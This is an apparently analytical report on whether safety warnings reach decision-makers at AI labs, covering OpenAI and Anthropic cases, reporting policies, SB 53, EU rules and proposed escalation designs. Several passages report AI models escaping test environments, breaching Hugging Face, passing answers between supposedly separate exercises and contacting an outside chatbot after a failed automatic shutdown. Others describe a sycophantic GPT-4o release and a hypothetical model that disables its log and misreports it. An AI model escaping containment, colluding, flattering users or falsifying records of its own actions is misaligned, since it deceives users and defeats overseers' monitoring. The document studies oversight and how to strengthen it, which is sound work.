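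False reassurance is the hardest damage to notice. The army brigade whose helicopter crashed in Washington had a system for reporting near misses, but its safety manager said nobody had used it to report a near collision with another aircraft. The brigade's pilots had said such paperwork was mostly the job of safety officers. Yet Homendy reports that army helicopters had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, often without the helicopter crews learning of it. An officer who looked only at the reporting system would have concluded that there was no problem.

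Reviewing every report does not prevent this either. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system flagged 874 possible safety risks around the airport. FAA staff reviewed them, mainly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same airspace.

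## What has happened to warnings inside AI labs?

Much less is public about AI labs than about NASA. Most of the record comes from the companies, people suing them and people who have left, all of whom have reasons to favour one version of events. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon took him back. An independent investigation followed, but it produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker article.

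### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of how the update came to be released.

Before OpenAI launched the new version, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had already been discussing sycophancy as a risk, but the testers did not name it as the problem, and the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and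 on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version.

Here, decision-makers heard a warning and overruled it, and OpenAI has called the decision wrong. The user trial was weak evidence against the testers' warning because it measured whether people liked the model. People tend to like flattery, so the fault that worried the testers could have improved the trial's results.

It is harder to judge whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the others also felt off to someone but turned out fine. Under the cost-loss rule, a 5% chance of serious trouble justifies a week's delay if the delay would do less than a twentieth as much damage as a bad release. Unease among several experts could easily indicate a 5% chance, unless they feel uneasy about every update.

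OpenAI's account doesn't say who made the decision or how the testers' doubts reached them. "Slightly off" may be the testers' own wording or a manager's summary of something stronger. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

### The account that OpenAI did not report to the police

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI blocked the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

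Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. Who made that decision is in dispute, and even two summaries of the same Wall Street Journal report differ. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the dozen employees themselves, while The Decoder attributes it to management.

People who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits in September 2026 that go further. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, sets out their claims and the company's reply:

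| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged and blocked the account without telling the police | Both sides agree |
| Its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police | The plaintiffs allege this |
| The global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them, and Altman approved | The plaintiffs allege this, partly "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge |
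| Lehane had no part in the decision, and the investigators do not report to him | Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says so, adding that they report to him |

Kwon also denied that politics or public relations played any part. His quoted remarks leave open whether the investigators recommended calling the police.

Employees noticed the danger and argued about it, so silence does not explain this case. The plaintiffs allege that executives overruled a clear recommendation. If the employees instead decided for themselves, there may have been no recommendation to overrule, and they made a difficult judgment that turned out terribly.

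OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police may have mattered more than anyone's motives. A spokesperson said the user's activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm. The shooting came eight months later. A threat can be credible long before it is imminent, so staff could have applied the rule honestly and still not reported the user. A looser rule would send the police to more people who were only writing fiction or venting. It is also uncertain whether a report in June would have prevented the killings. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

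### Alerts about models under test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company later admitted missing and failing to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out.

At least some of these signs seem to have gone unnoticed, so managers would have had no alerts about them to pass on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, before the breach, the company focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

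In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models used an internal software store as a message board to exchange answers between training exercises that were supposed to be separate. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*) that models had improved faster than the company expected, but that it could also do some things better internally. It is unclear when staff first learned of each incident, so the 11 months between the first one and its disclosure don't show that managers withheld it for that long.

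After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI changed what happens when its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced when they had to show that a launch was dangerous. The first alert also bypasses the chain of managers and goes to people who can act.

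The arrangement was soon tested when, on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the timeline. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

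The warning reached a person in at most 18 minutes, but the response took five times the 30 minutes the rule allowed. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the shutdown had worked. Paging three teams at once also risks each one leaving the problem to the others, though there is no evidence that this happened here. OpenAI then paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's security upgrades after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient.

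### A warning that stopped some of the work

The clearest public example of a warning that changed a lab's plans also comes from OpenAI. In early August 2026, its staff were testing whether Astra, a then-unreleased model, could attack computer systems. OpenAI had already defined its highest risk rating, "Critical". A model can meet that definition in several ways, including by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

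| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| First days of August | Tests and expert assessments find that Astra is much better at hacking than earlier models |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes in the evening that it cannot rule out a Critical rating |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and says its largest planned run of this kind is still on hold |
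| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It says that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards are good enough for release |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first steps, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the last two. The danger was real, since Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack during one evaluation, and took control of a computer through a well-protected browser in another.

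The testers' finding took days to reach people who could pause the work, and they paused some of it. The GPT-4o testers could report only an impression, with no agreed standard to compare it with. Astra's testers had measurements and a written definition of Critical, and OpenAI had already committed to stronger safeguards for any model that met that definition. A manager who wanted to play down the result would have had to explain why the definition did not apply.

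However, the Hugging Face breach had happened only weeks before. OpenAI gives both the breach and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, and *Path to Astra* connects the two-week pause mainly to the breach. Leaders who had just had to explain a break-in were probably easier to persuade. It's impossible to tell whether the same test results would have led to a slowdown without the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms the slowdown but relies on what the company told Axios reporters. The pause was partial and short. On 28 August, the day the large run restarted, OpenAI began training a model that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI paused to strengthen security before continuing, so a short, partial pause doesn't mean the warning failed.

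### Were the people who left unheard or outvoted?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but went ahead because they were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed no competitor would be as careful.

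Two colleagues still at Anthropic largely agreed in public with the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation, though it had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

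If Marks is right, managers can't be keeping Anthropic's executives ignorant of the general danger. But an executive can fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still not know that a particular model switched off its log in 3 of 40 runs. Managers have more reason to filter a test result that would delay next week's release than a belief their bosses already hold.

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 with a different complaint. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay explaining his decision, he wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to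 consider big changes" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

Robinson's account fits neither description well. In the quoted passages, he describes people who rarely had time to form a larger objection or argue for it, and he does not accuse managers of burying his warnings or executives of rejecting them. The closest match is silence, though caused by haste rather than fear. His job let him raise concerns at every launch, but a launch report covers whether one model is ready. He objected to the company's whole method of releasing models and correcting problems as they appear, which no single launch report would have settled.

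Some earlier evidence supports him on the shortage of time. In April 2025, anonymous insiders said OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases by the whistleblower support group AIWI. They also recalled that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into an evaluation. A test lasting a few days could miss such capabilities, and staff would then have no warning to pass on.

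OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps improving its safety measures and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, which suggests that most of its workforce, like Anthropic's, is fairly new.

Older departures from OpenAI mostly fit the pattern in which leaders hear a concern but give other priorities more weight. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the "superalignment" team he helped lead. According to the New Yorker report that Tech Brew summarises, the team got 1% to 2%. If that is accurate, the leaders publicly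 accepted the argument for the work but then withheld most of the computing power they had promised for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same year, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. His complaint is about warnings to the public, and his colleagues may have been able to speak freely inside the company.

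Some warnings from the most senior executives were about Altman himself. In 2023 Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told staff that she was not comfortable with him leading the company to human-level AI, according to an Atlantic article that Fortune (2025) cites. Ilya Sutskever, another executive, had similar doubts. The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman and did so that November, reportedly over his leadership and how he communicated with the board, particularly about safety. Most of the staff revolted, and he was back within about a week.

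### Dismissals and anonymous interviews

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny mentions the dismissals alongside Robinson's resignation but gives no evidence that they are linked. It is not publicly established that the three had raised concerns, so it would be wrong to count the dismissals as retaliation. A company also has good reasons to protect its secrets, especially when a leak could help someone steal a dangerous model.

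But colleagues may suspect retaliation anyway, as Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict. Staff who hear only that three safety researchers have gone may become more careful about what they write down. AIWI also lists a report that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and email, to trace the sources of news stories. That report could have the same effect. AIWI did not ask the companies in its collection for their side.

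In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees at leading labs felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

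The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) describes a split between ordinary researchers and executives. The interviews support only the weaker claim that people inside these companies are arguing about this subject rather than staying silent. Reporters can't easily tell whether the executives haven't heard the researchers' evidence or have heard it and disagree. Researchers whose advice is repeatedly rejected may think their bosses don't understand it when in fact they disagree with it. The sources are also anonymous, and people who are content with their executives have less reason to contact a reporter.

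OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose early training the company had delayed to improve security. That delay may be another case in which a warning worked, but Anthropic did not say who had asked for it.

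### The missing managers

Most accounts of these cases describe an employee and an executive or a whole company, but rarely the people in between. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update mentions expert testers, then attributes the launch decision to "we". In the Tumbler Ridge case, it is disputed whether any manager above the dozen employees took part.

There are a few exceptions, in which managers supported a warning. According to AIWI, Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, had her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of AI, but more senior executives blocked its publication. She then lost her job, although Google maintained that she had resigned. Hubinger and Marks, who lead teams at Anthropic and so are probably middle managers too, publicly amplified Coxon's warning.

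None of these managers filtered a concern, but they are a misleading sample, because a manager who defends a researcher in public becomes known for it, while one who changes "the model disabled its log" to "one item open" is unlikely to be found out unless a reporter obtains both versions. Executives are also more newsworthy than team leads, and lawyers have more to gain from suing a company over its chief executive's decisions.

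AIWI published only 22 of the more than 70 known cases it reviewed, 16 of them based on anonymous disclosures to journalists. In all six named cases, people tried internal routes before going outside. This can't show that internal routes usually fail, because someone whose manager solved the problem would have had no reason to go outside and would not be in the collection.

The number of public cases is a poor guide to how many warnings a lab loses. In a hypothetical example, two labs each have 1,000 serious concerns. Managers at the first lose 50 of them, and one in ten of those eventually becomes public. Managers at the second lose 500, but only one in a hundred of those becomes public because the staff are more frightened or better paid. Both labs have five public cases, although the second loses ten times as many warnings.

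Money can affect how many cases become public. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to a forum post that AIWI cites, more than 500 other former employees had been bound by such agreements. Some of them may have been middle managers who could describe what they did with a warning, or what their own bosses told them to do with it.

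OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work on biological and cyber dangers into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article gives a reasonable argument for the change, which is that warnings can get filed and forgotten in a central team, far from the engineers who could fix the problem. The drawback is that an evaluator may now report to a manager who also has a product to deliver. Whether the change helps overall depends on what those managers do with bad results, and no public information shows that.

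The best evidence would be successive versions of the same finding, like those from NASA's four reviews in February 1985. No public case from an AI lab includes such a series. Without one, middle managers at these companies could be passing on nearly everything important or losing half of it.

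## What reporting routes do AI labs have, and what does the law require?

Outsiders can read some of the rules that middle managers at AI labs work under, but they can't see what those managers do with warnings. OpenAI has published its full reporting policy, and Anthropic has published part of its own. California's law on reporting routes took effect in January 2026. Most of these rules apply only once someone files a report. The evaluator who found that a model had switched off its log in 3 of 40 runs told her team lead but hasn't filed a report.

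### How a concern travels at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contract staff and anyone else who provides services to the company. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include unsafe model behaviour, weak monitoring and gaps in the launch process. The evaluator's finding qualifies. She only has to reasonably believe that the concern needs more attention, and doesn't have to identify a broken rule.

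OpenAI prefers staff to raise concerns in the course of normal work, because resolving them can take a lot of context. But anyone can go to the Compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service run by Compliance that started in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026). Under the policy, Compliance has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, though it can send the reporter questions through the line. If a concern comes from a test that only one person ran, a team lead who knows this will still guess who reported it.

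Compliance and subject experts then check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is already in the proper hands, or take it to senior leaders, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group, or a committee of the board. OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation. Reports of misconduct do get one, and the two tracks differ in other ways:

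| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No stated deadline |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before anyone takes the case | None stated |
| What the reporter hears | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances, and news of the outcome where privacy allows | Notice that the review has ended, with no stated deadline |
| When the board hears | The Audit Committee may hear, depending on how serious the allegation is | The Safety and Security Committee hears "as appropriate" |

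OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety rules as misconduct, so the evaluator could expect an acknowledgement within two business days if she reported that a colleague had deliberately skipped a required test. No deadline would apply to a report that the model had disabled its log and lied about it, even with the release ten days away.

OpenAI has a reason to separate reports of rule-breaking from safety concerns. An investigator can usually establish whether someone broke a rule, but well-informed people may disagree about whether a model is safe enough. That doesn't explain why a safety concern has no deadline even for a first reply.

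Compliance's question is good for detecting filtering. A vice-president who has heard only "one item open" lacks the information she needs, whether or not the model is dangerous, and Compliance could discover this by comparing the evaluator's result with what she received. But the outcome depends heavily on which experts Compliance consults. If it asks the head of evaluations, who has already dismissed the result, the new route will probably produce the same answer as the old one.

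OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions and sound reasons, and whether they debated it meaningfully. This is fair, since some warnings should be overruled. However, the evaluator can't judge the debate if she doesn't know what three managers told the chief executive.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. Staff compile test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and her co-authors at the research organisation SaferAI, points out that leaders can decide without the group and that the board can reverse a decision.

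Results on the dangers that the framework tracks therefore reach the group routinely, through the reports, whether or not any manager is worried. Other findings reach it only if somebody chooses to send them. The April 2025 version of the framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but listed a model's undermining of safeguards only as a category for further research. The routine reports therefore might not have included a model that switches off its log. Astra's hacking ability, which led OpenAI to pause some training in August 2026, was in a tracked category.

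### What the other labs have published

Anthropic gives its staff three main channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting violations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy is Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework and reached version 3.4 in July.

The anonymous line is the best documented of the three. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a revision that added channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure what they have found.

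It would not help the evaluator much, because a model can misreport its own behaviour without the company having broken its policy. She might have a violation to report later if, for example, Anthropic left her result out of an assessment that had to include it. Until then, the general forum seems the closest fit, although it is meant for suggesting improvements and is an odd place to raise a warning that could delay a release.

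Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no reporting policy, or only fragments of one, when AIWI checked in December 2025. All three may have good internal routes, but an outsider can't tell whom their staff should approach about a dangerous model, who would investigate, or when the board would hear about it.

| Lab | Published reporting policy | Who receives a safety concern | Speak-up score from Stelling and colleagues |
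|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, covering misconduct and AI safety | Managers, Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line | 25% |
| Anthropic | Only for violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as of December 2025 | The Responsible Scaling Officer for violations, and a forum or alert system for other matters | 90% |
| xAI | None in full, as of December 2025 | Not public, though its safety framework promises protection for whistleblowers | 75% |
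| Google DeepMind | None in full, as of December 2025 | Not public | 10% or less |
| Meta | None in full, as of December 2025 | Not public | 10% or less |

### What the outside assessments measure

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking commitments that a competitor had already made.

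On the speak-up criterion, Anthropic got credit for anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

OpenAI's score of 25% is misleading on its own. The graders marked it down because its framework did not promise to protect people from retaliation. But OpenAI had published a separate whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and the current version forbids retaliation in detail. xAI scored three times as much without publishing a full policy. The criterion covers only what a company wrote in one document. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them. The grades also predate both OpenAI's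 current policy and Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework in February 2026.

The separate criterion for escalation mostly concerned emergencies. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. A company could score well on both criteria and still have team leads who soften warnings.

AIWI's campaign, launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, assesses only how open companies are. It asks them to publish first their policies and then what happens when people use those policies, including the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. No AI company had regularly published such results by December 2025, though Anthropic had promised to monitor its system and had informally released some information about its use. These figures would be more informative than a policy, but they would still omit warnings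 that people gave only to their managers.

AIWI also cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their companies, as had 95% of those whose retaliation cases the regulator documented. These figures don't show how likely internal reporters are to face retaliation, because they omit people whose managers fixed the problem, as does AIWI's own collection of cases. Also, a company can hardly punish someone who went to the regulator in secret, which raises the share of internal reporters among retaliation cases.

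### Comparing a lab's account with the evidence behind it

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of that report to judge the danger from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

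The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misaligned goals. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

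METR had much more access for its next assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out.

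The October review shows that a company's public account can be more reassuring than its internal one. But the reviewers were comparing the internal and public versions of a finished report, so they could notice an example missing from the public one, but not a test result that a team lead had dropped months before anyone drafted either. To find that, a reviewer would need to see the original results or talk to the people who produced them, which evaluators placed inside a lab might be able to do.

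Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's managers and board, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

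The Act's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous behaviour should qualify, but a product engineer who saw the same behaviour in a log might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

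A protected employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The evaluator may find it hard to judge whether 3 bad runs on a routine server job point to a risk that serious.

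Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting process. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in a report from receiving that report. OpenAI's published policy mentions neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reporting, although the company may provide both under internal procedures.

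These rules ensure that a report eventually reaches people above the managers who might have stopped it, but they are slow. If the evaluator reports ten days before the release, the first update she must be given could arrive almost three weeks after the release. If directors receive reports on one fixed day each quarter, the chance that this day falls in the ten days before the release is about 11%.

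The Act makes it easier to prove retaliation, which is otherwise hard because it depends on the company's motive. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to a penalty, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies doing.

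Filtering can also cause a company to miss its legal duties. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer needs to judge whether the evaluator's finding meets that definition, but is unlikely to consider the question after reading "some anomalies in a logging test".

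### The European rules

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. An appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers among those protected.

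The EU Whistleblower Directive protects staff only when they report breaches of EU law. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. If a model misreports its behaviour, that isn't in itself a breach, but releasing the model without assessing the risk might be. Staff who go to the press are protected only in limited cases, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time or when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

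Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Code's safety chapter asks for a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal channels that people use and managers act on. These address the middle-management problem more directly than anything in SB 53, because a survey can detect concerns that nobody filed. But they don't require any particular manager to do anything.

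### The American bill

No general federal law protects an employee of a private AI lab who warns of a danger that isn't illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger isn't catastrophic (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). It would protect both internal and external reports, and stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

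In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. It had still not been voted on in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September. Federal law could also weaken protection in California. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53.

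### What must a manager do with an informal warning?

Suppose the evaluator tells her team lead about the 3 bad runs in their weekly meeting. He says he'll look into it, then forgets.

| Rule | Does it protect her? | What must the team lead do? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Yes, if she spoke in good faith | "Promptly escalate" concerns, with no deadline |
| SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believed the danger was serious enough | Nothing beyond not retaliating |
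| EU directive | Only if the warning concerned a breach of EU law and she used a route that the directive recognises | Nothing beyond not retaliating |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes, if she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific | Nothing beyond not retaliating |

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a concern to someone with authority over her, so telling her team lead could count as a protected disclosure. But the law requires the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors only for concerns raised through the anonymous process. Unless she also uses that process, the law doesn't require her warning to go beyond the team lead.

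Only OpenAI has a published rule requiring managers to pass concerns on, and it is easy to satisfy or overlook. The policy encourages staff to discuss safety as part of their normal work, so a team lead can in good faith treat a concern as just another technical discussion. He doesn't have to write anything down, pass on the finding in the evaluator's own words or tell her what he decided. The policy provides for disciplining managers who retaliate, but not those who fail to pass concerns on.

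The same OpenAI policy forbids retaliation against anyone who helps a colleague raise a concern, which should cover a team lead who takes the evaluator's result to the vice-president. However, the policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, and a team lead who has delayed a release may find it hard to tell these apart from a penalty.

A strict legal duty on every manager would push team leads to forward everything, and staff might stop thinking aloud in front of them. The EU directive already contains a narrower duty for public authorities. When an official who doesn't normally handle whistleblower reports receives one, the authority must ensure that the official promptly forwards it, unchanged, to the staff who do. The directive places no such duty on managers in private companies.

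## How could an AI lab design an escalation path that survives rapid growth?

If the evaluator's team lead forgets about the 3 bad runs, the law won't get her finding any further, but the lab's own rules could. No known published test covers a complete escalation path at an AI lab, so a design has to combine parts whose evidence varies widely. A part is "tested elsewhere" if someone has used it, or tried it in an experiment, and reported what happened. It is "inferred" if research or past failures suggest it would help, and "untried" if there is no known public record of anyone using it for this purpose.

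| Part of the design | What it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written triggers | A manager deciding that a listed danger isn't worth mentioning | Tested elsewhere, in one case: a definition written in advance helped Astra's testers get some training paused |
| A deadline after which a concern moves up by itself | A concern dying in an inbox | Inferred, since existing time limits cover formal disputes and software alerts |
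| Original wording and evidence attached | "One item open" | Inferred from NASA's four reviews in February 1985 |
| A receiver outside the product line who can delay a release | People with a launch date judging the warning alone | Tested elsewhere: NASA's technical authorities, and teams of AI agents |
| A reasoned answer | Mistakes that nobody corrects, and a sense of futility | Inferred from research on health-care teams |
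| Reviewers in proportion to concerns | A queue longer than the time left to act | Inferred from simple arithmetic |
| Training for new managers, practice concerns, and a fresh test at each doubling of staff | A path that worked once and has quietly stopped working | Untried |

### How the path would carry one finding

A written trigger is a rule that a certain kind of result must go to a designated recipient, whatever managers think of it. One might read, "If a model disables, alters or misreports a record of its own actions, even once, the result goes to the safety reviewer the same day." The safety reviewer is a senior member of the independent safety function who can delay a release. Under this rule, the evaluator's finding would go to the reviewer after the first bad run, so neither she nor her team lead would have to decide whether 3 bad runs in 40 were serious.

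Escalation triggers work best when they describe something a tester can see, such as a log that has stopped. Managers can check that in an afternoon, but they could argue for weeks about whether a model has crossed an early-warning threshold. Even with extensive access to Anthropic's data, METR could conclude only that the company's models had plausibly crossed one.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a trigger might have helped. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule requiring them to escalate all such traffic would not have relied on anyone understanding it. However, they would probably have escalated many harmless faults too, and it is easy to choose the right trigger in hindsight.

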